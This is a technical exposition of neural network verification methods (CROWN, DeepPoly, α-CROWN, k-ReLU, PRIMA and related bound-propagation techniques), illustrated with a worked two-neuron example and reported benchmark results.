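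The line with α = 1 matches the ReLU when z is positive and lies below it when z is negative. At the corner (1, −2), where the bound is lowest, z is −0.5. There the line with α = 1 gives only x3 ≥ −0.5, while the line with α = 5/6 gives x3 ≥ −5/12, and the bound on f differs by the same 1/12. A smaller area means a smaller average gap over the neuron's range, but the final bound depends on the gap at one input. Later methods therefore choose α by optimising the bound on f itself.

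Neither rule proves the property, even though it is true.

### Bounds for the neurons in between

The lines for each unstable neuron depend on its pre-activation bounds, l and u. In the example, these bounds are exact because both hidden neurons take their inputs directly from x1 and x2. In a deeper network, a later neuron's input depends on earlier ReLUs and must be bounded too.

The same procedure computes l and u. The input z of any neuron is a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs, just as f is, so backward substitution from z gives l. Backward substitution from −z gives a lower bound on −z, and reversing its sign gives u. The program first computes bounds for the first hidden layer, which requires no lines. It then uses those bounds to draw the lines it needs to bound the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

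In Singh and colleagues' example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the first layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and a neuron in the second layer adds the two. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2 and an output between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives the sum an upper bound of 4. Each ReLU's upper line is 0.5z + 1. Adding the lines gives

0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2,

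which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. The improvement carries forward, because tighter values of l and u bring the two lines closer together in the next layer and can show that some neurons are stable.

### Why the result is a valid bound

Induction over the layers shows that the computed l and u enclose z for every neuron and every input x in the region. Singh and colleagues give essentially this argument for DeepPoly.

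For the first layer, z is a linear function of x, so the formula for minimising a linear function gives the exact minimum and maximum of z.

Now suppose the claim holds for every layer up to layer k, and take a neuron in layer k + 1 with input z. Each neuron in an earlier layer stays within its l and u, so both of its lines are valid at every x in the region. Backward substitution starts with an expression equal to z. Replacing a ReLU's output with its lower line where the coefficient is positive, or its upper line where the coefficient is negative, cannot increase the expression's value at x. Replacing a neuron's input with its weighted sum leaves the value unchanged. After finitely many replacements, the expression contains only the network's inputs, and its value at x is at most z(x). Its minimum over the region is l, so l ≤ z(x) for every x in the region. The same reasoning for −z gives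 z(x) ≤ u.

The objective f is also a linear expression in the last hidden layer's outputs, so the same step shows that lb ≤ f(x) for every x in the region. The proof holds for any α between 0 and 1, so a poor choice of α can make the bound loose but not false. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a later section covers rounding error.

The induction requires only that two lines enclose the ReLU between l and u, so it works for any other function with two such lines. CROWN and DeepPoly both apply it to sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped curves with no straight pieces for an exact solver to split on. Where such a curve bends downward, the line through its two endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it, and where it bends upward, the tangent is the lower line and the endpoint line is the upper one. If the range includes both parts, CROWN draws the upper line from the left endpoint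 to a tangent point right of zero, which it finds by binary search. It draws the lower line in the same way, from the right endpoint to a tangent point left of zero. Later verifiers use similar bounds for softmax and for products of two variables, both of which transformers use.

### What happened to the "or"

An exact solver treats the on and off cases of x4 separately. The linear bounds replace both cases with two inequalities, y ≥ αz and y ≤ (z + 4)/3. Both hold whether the neuron is on or off, so there is no need to split into cases. The resulting bound on f covers all four on/off combinations, including the one that cannot occur.

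But the inequalities also allow values that the neuron cannot produce. At z = −1, for example, the real output is 0, but the upper line allows anything up to 1. These extra values are why the computed bound falls below 0.5.

Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line per neuron to prevent exponential growth in the number of expressions. The triangle relaxation has two, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and using both would give a tighter enclosure. But each neuron with a positive coefficient would then have two possible replacements, so an expression with p such neurons would become 2^p expressions.

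The running time is therefore polynomial. Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons each. Moving the expressions for all n neurons of a layer back by one layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. The neurons in layer k need about k such steps, so the total is proportional to m²n³. Running the network once takes about mn² operations. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, computing the bound takes roughly 7,000 times as many operations as a single run.

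Nearly all of that computation goes into the pre-activation bounds l and u. Once these are known, bounding f takes a single backward pass. Wong and Kolter call computing them the "poorest-scaling aspect" of their approach. Singh and colleagues point out that a verifier can save time by stopping the substitution before it reaches the input and inserting the known ranges of the neurons at the layer where it stops, but the resulting bounds are looser. In the example network, stopping immediately and inserting the ranges of x3 and x4 gives the interval bound of −1 again.

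### The first experiments

Weng and colleagues measured certified radii. A certified radius is the largest ε for which the method can prove that no change of size ε or less turns the prediction into a particular wrong class. Fast-Lin finds it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds for each ε it tries. The Fast-Lin and CROWN papers call these radii "lower bounds", meaning lower bounds on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, not on f.

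Weng and colleagues could compare Fast-Lin's certified radius with the exact distance computed by Reluplex on networks with 20 neurons per layer. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel. With two layers, the average certified radius was 0.031 and the exact distance was 0.078. With three layers, they were 0.023 and 0.068. Fast-Lin thus certified between a third and two fifths of the exact distance, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

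Reluplex could not handle larger networks, so the certified radii there are compared with attacks, which give an upper limit on the true distance. The gap widened with depth. For MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the smallest successful attack was about 4 times the certified radius with two layers, 7 times with three and 16 times with four. Some of this gap may be due to weak attacks. Solving linear programs increased the certified radius only slightly. On the three-layer network, they certified a radius of 0.0243 in 53 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.0222 in 1.1 seconds.

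Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid such gaps on every network. Weng and colleagues proved this for regions that limit the sum of all changes to the input. No such algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

Zhang and colleagues report that, with a limit on the change to each pixel, CROWN's slope rule gave an average certified radius 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The rule is therefore better on average on these larger networks, although it gives a worse bound on the example network. It is also slower, because the two bounds on each neuron no longer share their coefficients. CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network, compared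 with 1.5 for Fast-Lin, and 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 9.

Wong and Kolter used their bound for training as well as verification, and found that how much it could prove depended heavily on how the network was trained. They trained a convolutional digit classifier to make the bound as high as possible when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The trained network misclassified 1.80% of the unmodified test images. The bound proved that at most 5.82% could be misclassified after such a change, and an attack caused errors on 4.11%, so less than 2% of the images remained undecided. With ordinary training, the same architecture misclassified only 1.07% of the unmodified images, but the attack raised this to 81.68%, and the bound did not prove robustness for any image.

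Neurify also splits neurons when the bound is too loose, so its results are harder to attribute to the bound alone. Wang and colleagues report that it was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex and 20 times faster than ReluVal, and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly against AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties, while AI2 was the slowest and proved the fewest. The remaining tests compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set. The table shows some of the results. The fully connected networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the convolutional ones were trained with methods designed to make verification easier.

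| Network | Hidden neurons | Change allowed per pixel | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Average time, DeepZ / DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 9 hidden layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly up to 4 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly up to 2.5 times faster |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s / 50 s |
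| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s / 61 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s / 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s / 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s / 331 s |

The largest of these networks has almost 300 times as many neurons as the aircraft networks on which Reluplex had taken hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of linear bounds, because the large networks were specially trained and the properties were different. DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ on convolutional networks because zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in convolutional layers. A later implementation for graphics processors, GPUPoly, matches DeepPoly's precision and is much faster on most networks, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021).

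DeepPoly's lead over DeepZ was widest on networks with S-shaped activation functions. On a tanh network where each pixel could change by up to 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties and DeepZ proved 1%.

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that the network with 610 hidden neurons recognises a particular 3 at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel changes by up to 0.001 before the rotation. A single box containing all the rotated images also contained many other images, and the proof failed. It succeeded when they divided the range of angles into 220 parts and computed a separate bound for each, which took about eight minutes in total.

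DeepZ sometimes proves slightly more properties than DeepPoly in Singh and colleagues' own results, although they describe DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors. In the table, DeepZ proves 79% of the properties at a change of 0.2 and DeepPoly proves 78%. On a smaller convolutional network with the same kind of training, DeepZ is slightly ahead for changes of up to 0.1, but at 0.12 it proves 53% and DeepPoly proves 70%. DeepZ uses parallel lines and DeepPoly uses the lines with the smallest area between them, so DeepZ's small leads probably have the same cause as the result in the example network, where the line that fits the neuron better gives the worse bound on f.

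## 2019 to 2021: the best bound when neurons are relaxed one at a time

On the example network, the methods of 2018 and 2019 gave lower bounds of −1/12 and −1/6, both slightly too low to prove the property. Each method gave every unstable neuron a single lower line and fixed its slope by a rule, before the slope's effect on the bound for f was known. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers worked out how tight a bound can be when the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, and found a fast way to compute such bounds.

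### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the graph of the ReLU consists of two straight pieces. One runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle with these three corners is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Ehlers introduced this relaxation in Planet, and it consists of three inequalities:

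y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The pairs of lines in the previous section enclose this triangle and some extra space. For x3 in the example network, the triangle has an area of 0.625, compared with 0.75 between CROWN's lines and 1.25 between the parallel lines.

Using the triangle for every unstable neuron turns verification into a single linear program that minimises f. Its variables are the network's inputs and the input and output of each neuron. Its constraints are the input region, the weighted sums, the three inequalities for each unstable neuron, and y = z or y = 0 for each stable one. Every real run of the network on an input in the region satisfies these constraints, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum f*.

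In the example, f = x3 − x4 + 1. The program makes f small by moving x3 down to the larger of its two lower limits and x4 up to its upper line, (x1 + x2)/3 + 1. What remains is to minimise

max(0, −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) − (x1 + x2)/3

over the rectangle. This expression always falls as x1 rises, so x1 = 1. Writing t for x2 + 1 then leaves max(0, t/2) − t/3, which equals t/6 when t is positive and −t/3 when t is negative. Its smallest value is 0, at t = 0. The linear program's optimum is therefore 0, at x = (1, −1), and this proves x5 ≤ 0 without splitting either neuron.

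### The false point at (1, −1)

The bound of 0 is still 0.5 below the true minimum because the triangle allows outputs that the real neuron can't produce from the same input. The program reaches 0 at (1, −1), where the input to x3 is 0, so x3 = 0, as in the real network. The input to x4 is −1, so the real x4 is 0, but the triangle allows x4 = 1. The program therefore computes f = 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, while the network gives f = 1.

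The relaxation makes no error at (1, 2), where f reaches its minimum of 0.5. The input to x4 there is 2, the end of its range, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The bound is too low only because an error of 1 at another point, where f is higher, brings the relaxed value below 0.5.

The false value x4 = 1 lies on the triangle's upper side, halfway between (−4, 0) and (2, 2). It is an equal mixture of the neuron being off with input −4 and on with input 2. The first case occurs only at the corner (−1, −2) and the second only at (1, 2). The midpoint of those corners is (0, 0), but the triangle also allows the mixture at (1, −1) because it relates x4 only to its input z, which is −1 at both (0, 0) and (1, −1).

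The linear program cannot prove the slightly stronger property f ≥ 0.25, although f never falls below 0.5. To prove it, a verifier has to relax several neurons together or split neurons into cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses false points like the one that prevents this proof to decide which neuron to split.

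### One limit for many methods

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the linear program limits the bounds available to any verifier that encloses each nonlinear layer between a convex function below and a concave function above. Their framework includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly and the method of Wong and Kolter. For a ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses triangles and the best pre-activation bounds the framework can provide.

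Wong and Kolter had worked with the dual of the relaxed problem, while other researchers had taken the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact ReLUs. Salman and colleagues proved that the best value of either dual equals the minimum of the linear program, so keeping the exact ReLUs does not give a tighter bound. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows, with the tightest convex enclosure of each function in place of the triangle.

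Rewriting the network does not always help. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyse any finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. For example, the larger of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the larger input never exceeds 1.

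### Measuring the barrier

The barrier would matter little in practice if it were close to the true minimum. To check this, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound in the framework for networks that classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

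The first experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. Successful attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues gives both bounds, which are equal if it finishes on every image within its one-hour time limit. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

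| Training | Change allowed per pixel | Errors found by attack | Limits from exact solver | Upper limit from best relaxation | Upper limit from Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11% to 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
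| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To raise Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the exact solver proved that at most 13.48% of the images can be misclassified, while the best relaxation could not rule out errors on 26.41%. At least 12.9% of the images are therefore robust, but no method in the framework can prove it. In the fourth row, this is true of at least 27% of the images. Solving the linear programs lowered Wong and Kolter's limit by about nine or ten percentage points in the first four rows, which still left most of the gap between their limit and the exact solver's. In the last row, where training had already made the network easy to verify, the improvement was about one point.

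The second experiment compared certified radii with the smallest change an attack needed, for ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius. The ratio stayed below 1.5 for those trained to raise Wong and Kolter's bound, and was between 1.5 and 2 for CIFAR-10 networks with every kind of training. The true distance lies between the certified radius and the attack's distance, so weak attacks may explain part of these ratios. But in the table, the attack finds almost as many errors as the exact solver, which suggests that the relaxation causes much of the gap.

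Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. Each unstable neuron adds some error. Loose ranges in early layers make later ranges even looser. The relaxation also treats the inputs to a layer's neurons as free to take any combination of values within their ranges. In the example, the ranges allow x3 to receive −0.5 while x4 receives 2, but x3 receives −0.5 only at (1, −2) and x4 receives 2 only at (1, 2).

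In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the error from such impossible combinations geometric loss. It is especially large when the input region is a ball, which happens when a property limits the Euclidean size of a change. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. Chiu and colleagues distinguish geometric loss from functional loss, which comes from choosing poor lines over the box. The optimised slopes described next can remove functional loss but not geometric loss.

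### α-CROWN: treating the slope as a variable

A method that takes CPU-years is impractical for everyday verification. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got similar bounds from backward substitution, without a linear programming solver. The lower line y ≥ αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, so they searched for the values of α, one per unstable neuron, that make lb as high as possible. The method is now known as α-CROWN.

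For the example network, leaving α open in the bound from the previous section and collecting the terms gives

f ≥ α − (0.5α + 1/3)x1 + (0.5α − 1/3)x2.

The coefficient of x1 is always negative, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1, where this term contributes −0.5α − 1/3. The coefficient of x2 changes sign at α = 2/3. Because x2 lies between −2 and 2, the smallest contribution of its term is −2|0.5α − 1/3|, which equals −|α − 2/3|. Adding everything up gives

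lb(α) = 0.5α − 1/3 − |α − 2/3|.

The earlier results are points on this curve: α = 5/6 gives −1/12 and α = 1 gives −1/6. The maximum is at α = 2/3, where lb = 1/3 − 1/3 − 0 = 0. This is the linear program's optimum, and it proves x5 ≤ 0 with no split. With this slope the x2 term vanishes and the bound becomes

f ≥ (2/3)(1 − x1),

which cannot be negative because x1 never exceeds 1.

The best slope is α = 2/3, where the linear bound is equally low at two corners of the rectangle. When α is below 2/3, the bound is lowest at (1, 2), where the input to x3 is 1.5, so raising α raises lb at a rate of 1.5. When α is above 2/3, the bound is lowest at (1, −2), where the input to x3 is −0.5, so raising α lowers lb at a rate of 0.5.

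A large network has thousands of slopes, too many to plot lb against. But lb comes from a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so the software used to train neural networks can simultaneously compute how lb changes with each slope. The verifier moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises lb, resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1, and repeats. This is called projected gradient ascent, and it runs well on a graphics processor (GPU).

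In the example, CROWN's rule starts the search at α = 1, where the gradient is −0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the next slope is 0.8, which raises lb from −0.167 to −0.067. The step after that overshoots the peak, reaching α = 0.6 and lb = −0.1. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak. Overshooting doesn't affect soundness, because each of these values of lb is a valid lower bound on f. The verifier can keep the best one and stop as soon as one reaches 0. This example is unusually sensitive to the slope, because only α = 2/3 gives a bound of 0. When the best bound is well above 0, a range of slopes proves the property.

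*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and every slope set to 0 or 1. Each optimisation step adds a full backward pass.

The slopes also affect upper bounds, even though only the lower line has a free slope. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that a neuron's lower line is used in an upper bound wherever the neuron has a negative coefficient. The best slope for the upper bound may differ from the best slope for the lower bound, so their program, Luna, stores and optimises a separate set for each bound.

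### Why the best slopes match the linear program

The two methods are linked because, for a given z, the largest value of αz with α between 0 and 1 is max(0, z). The best α is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. Together, the inequalities y ≥ αz are therefore equivalent to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which are the two lower sides of the triangle.

The linear program for the example uses the best line at each input and then finds the worst input. α-CROWN reverses the order, finding the worst input for each slope and then the best slope. It therefore uses one slope for the whole rectangle, but this doesn't weaken the bound. The expression for the bound is linear in x when α is fixed and linear in α when x is fixed, so by a standard minimax theorem the order makes no difference, and both methods give 0.

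In deeper networks, slopes from different layers multiply each other, so this short argument no longer applies. Xu and colleagues rely on the duality results of Salman and colleagues, in which the slopes correspond to variables of the dual problem. With the same values of l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Gradient ascent may not find them because, as LeCates and Wu point out, the problem is nonconvex and the search can stop at a local optimum that is not the best.

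### Moving the pre-activation bounds too

α-CROWN would therefore seem to be at best equal to a linear program, but Xu and colleagues found that it often does better than the linear programs that verifiers used in practice. Those programs take l and u for every neuron as fixed numbers, usually from a quick method such as CROWN with its default slopes. The solver then finds the best possible bound on f for triangles that may be much too large.

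In α-CROWN, l and u also come from backward substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. The verifier can include this dependence when it computes the gradient of lb. For example, changing a slope in the first layer may narrow the range of a neuron in the third, which shrinks that neuron's triangle and raises lb.

Suppose a neuron deep in some network has a computed range of −4 to 2, like x4. At z = −1, its upper line allows an output as high as 1. If better slopes in earlier layers raise the lower bound on z to −2, the upper line becomes (z + 2)/2 and allows only 0.5 at the same point. If they raise the lower bound to 0, the neuron is stable and its error disappears. Better slopes can't tighten the ranges in the example network, because its only hidden layer already has exact ranges.

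A linear programming solver cannot make the same adjustment within a single program. The upper line multiplies z by u/(u − l), so if l and u were variables, the constraints would no longer be linear.

Xu and colleagues plotted the effect for one problem. With default slopes, backward substitution gave a much lower bound than the linear program. As the slopes improved, its bound soon rose above the linear program's. When they built a second linear program from the improved ranges, its bound was slightly tighter than α-CROWN's, as the theory predicts.

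None of these results exceeds the limit that Salman and colleagues found. They solved a separate linear program for each end of every neuron's range, so their limit already includes the tightest ranges the framework allows. α-CROWN beats linear programs that use loose ranges, and it can approach the limit with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Narrower ranges can help a lot. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates l and u by running the network on random inputs from the region, then uses these estimates to draw the lines. The largest change it could certify was up to 3.62 times as large as with methods that give a full proof. The guarantee is only probabilistic, with at least 99% confidence. Sampled ranges can be narrower than the true ones, so some of the gain may come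 from leaving out values that do occur.

### Speed

Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes on a GPU is about 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. They tested the bound on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, using branch and bound, in which a verifier computes a new bound after every split. The verifier took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later one.

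For the deepest network, a verifier that used linear programs took an average of 2,855 seconds per property and exceeded the one-hour limit on 54% of them. α-CROWN took 82 seconds and ran out of time on 1.6%. Some of this speed came from processing many subproblems on the GPU at once, so Xu and colleagues also tested that change and the optimised slopes separately. Optimised slopes, which tighten the bounds, cut the average to 287 seconds even with one subproblem at a time. Processing subproblems together but leaving the slopes at their default values took 2,999 seconds, slightly longer than the linear programs.

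The method has since become standard. LeCates and Wu note that it underlies the top two verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both relied on the same Python implementation. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++, and its bounds were comparable to or tighter than that implementation's on the 2025 benchmarks Luna supports. Luna also took less time overall.

### Optimisable lines for other activation functions

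The family of valid lower lines is easy to write down for a ReLU but harder for other activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, which are smooth curves that dip below zero before rising. The language models GPT and BERT use GELU, and the LLaMA models use variants of Swish. α-CROWN uses hand-derived lines for some functions and breaks others into simpler operations that it relaxes one after another, which can add error at each step.

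Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replaced this work with one general rule called SLiR. The verifier picks any slope m, then shifts the line up or down until it is a sound bound. For an activation function g, the upper line is mz + b, where b is the largest value of g(z) − mz between l and u. The lower line uses the smallest value. Because every slope gives a sound line, gradient methods can search over slopes freely.

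For some functions, finding b takes only a few evaluations, because g(z) − mz can be largest only at l, at u, or where the derivative of g equals m. For tanh between −2 and 2 with a slope of 0.36, the candidates are the two endpoints and z = ±1.10 (to two decimals), where the derivative is 0.36. The largest value is just under 0.405, at z = 1.10, so 0.36z + 0.405 is a valid upper line. When no formula gives the points where the derivative equals m, SLiR encloses the function between chains of short line segments and uses those instead. It builds the chains once, before searching for slopes, and needs only a limit on how steep the function can be.

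Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on MNIST networks, using 100 images per activation function and letting each pixel change by up to 8/255. Both methods took 20 optimisation steps for each bound.

| Activation function | Images on which an attack found no violation | Proved by α-CROWN | Proved by SLiR before optimisation | Proved by SLiR after optimisation | Total time, α-CROWN / SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
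| GELU | 92 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 3,488 s / 5,794 s |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 3,959 s / 5,860 s |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 63 | 66 | 16,172 s / 6,213 s |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 81 | 86 | 3,625 s / 6,940 s |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 18 | 25 | 4,868 s / 6,808 s |

Most of SLiR's advantage comes from starting with better lines. For LiSHT, it proved 81 properties before any optimisation, and optimising the slopes added only five. The two tools are nearly equal where α-CROWN already has good hand-made lines. On a sigmoid network both proved 33 properties, and on a tanh network SLiR proved 21 and α-CROWN 20. For the functions that both tools support, SLiR's general rule takes 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

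Better lines do not remove the barrier for these functions either. On CIFAR-10 networks with a change of 1/255 per pixel, an attack found no violation for 60 of the 100 images with GELU, but SLiR proved the property for only 21 of them. With LiSHT, the attack found no violation for 56 images, and SLiR proved the property for none of them.

### Fitting the last linear bound to the region

Backward substitution ends by minimising a linear function of the inputs. This step is exact when the input region is a box. A verifier can enclose a region of another shape in a box, but the function's minimum over the box may then be at a corner outside the original region.

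In the example network, CROWN's slope of 1 gave f ≥ 1 − (5/6)x1 + (1/6)x2, whose minimum of −1/6, at the corner (1, −2), was too low to prove the property. If the property applied only to inputs with x2 ≥ x1 − 2, that corner would be excluded. The minimum would then be 0, at (1, −1), and the same slope would prove the property.

In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) make this last step exact with a small linear program. Its only variables are the network's inputs, so it takes much less computation than a program that includes every neuron. If the region is not convex, they divide it into convex pieces, solve one program for each, and take the worst result.

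One of their tests concerns a spacecraft approaching a dock, with octagonal limits on position and velocity. The controller is not a neural network, but the verifier bounds the system in the same way. To prove a property, the verifier must show that an objective stays positive. For four of the eight properties, a linear function gave a lower bound of −23.1 over the enclosing box. The same function gave 0.82 over the exact region, which proved all four immediately. None of the eight properties needed splitting, while the baseline, the Clip-and-Verify method of Zhou and colleagues, needed up to six subproblems for one property.

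Two larger tests involved neural networks that certify the stability of a robot arm and of a controlled epidemic. On the hardest part of the epidemic problem, Yarbrough and colleagues report a 47-fold drop in subproblems, from 42,543 to 909, but that comparison also changes the search procedure. When they kept Clip-and-Verify and replaced only its last step, the number fell by about 10%, to 38,125. On the robot arm, the same replacement cut the largest subproblem count from 36,372 to 2,198, so the benefit of an exact fit varies widely between problems.

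Their main speed result, 6.1 times faster on one processor core than α,β-CROWN on a GPU, also has more than one cause. α,β-CROWN took 25,665 seconds on the GPU to process the epidemic problem as a whole. Dividing the problem into regions cut Clip-and-Verify's time to 6,078 seconds on a single core, and the simple search with exact fitting took 4,178 seconds.

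## Since 2019: relaxing several neurons together

The triangle linear program gave a bound of 0 for the example network, 0.5 below the true minimum, because it allowed x3 = 0 and x4 = 1 at the input (1, −1), values the network cannot produce there. A verifier can rule out such combinations without splitting any neuron by adding linear constraints that involve several neurons at once.

Write z3 and z4 for the inputs to the two hidden neurons. Their difference is

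z4 − z3 = (x1 + x2 − 1) − (−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1) = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 2,

which is largest at the corner (1, 2), where it equals 0.5. So z4 ≤ z3 + 0.5 on the whole rectangle, and the outputs obey the same limit:

x4 ≤ x3 + 0.5.

The constraint x4 ≤ x3 + 0.5 holds whether x4 is off or on. If x4 is off, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0.5. If x4 is on, then x4 = z4 ≤ z3 + 0.5 ≤ x3 + 0.5, because a ReLU's output is never less than its input. The false point violates this constraint, since 1 is more than 0.5. The constraint also gives f = x3 − x4 + 1 ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum.

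The tightest convex relaxation of the pair is the convex hull of all combinations of z3, z4, x3 and x4 that occur in the rectangle. Because f is linear in x3 and x4, it has the same minimum on this hull as on the combinations themselves, so the hull gives a lower bound of 0.5. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer if the hull covers every neuron in the layer. But a layer with n unstable neurons has up to 2^n on/off combinations, and computing the full hull requires handling all of them, so practical methods compute only part of the hull.

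### Small groups of neurons

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, divided each layer into groups of k neurons and relaxed the neurons in each group together. Their method, k-ReLU, first bounds every combination of the group's inputs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, not all zero. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints, or eight for a pair. k-ReLU then cuts the shape they define into one piece for each on/off combination, adds the ReLU outputs to each piece, and takes the convex hull of all the pieces. The method still splits into 2^k cases, but only within each group, and it merges them into one set of inequalities before bounding f.

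In the example network, z4 − z3 ≤ 0.5 is one of the eight constraints, so k-ReLU with k = 2 finds the exact minimum. It also repairs the DeepPoly example of ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, by lowering the upper bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2. For this pair, with inputs z1 and z2 and outputs y1 and y2, k-ReLU adds

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the right side is 1 + x1, which is at most 2.

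Computing a hull takes time exponential in k in the worst case. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues computed it directly only for pairs and triples, and built constraints for larger groups from the hulls of smaller subsets. They grouped neurons with large triangles together, because relaxing those jointly can improve precision the most. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, their box enclosing all possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has one dimension for each of the ten digit scores, so the billionfold drop from separate triangles to triples means the range of each score became about eight times narrower on average.

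*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact hulls with approximations that take polynomial time to compute, so it could process up to 100 times as many groups as k-ReLU. It adds the neurons' outputs one at a time so that it can work in fewer dimensions. It also encloses each hull in a slightly larger shape, which keeps the constraints sound, and the approximation is exact in up to three dimensions. PRIMA's groups typically contain three to five neurons and can overlap, which links more neurons to one another.

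PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh. Müller and colleagues report that it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

### One neuron and all its inputs

A verifier can also remove the false value of x4 without involving x3. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the convex hull of a neuron's output and all its inputs, each within its own range, instead of the convex hull of the output and the inputs' weighted sum.

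For x4, this hull has two upper limits in place of the triangle's one:

x4 ≤ (x2 + 2)/2 and x4 ≤ x1 + 1.

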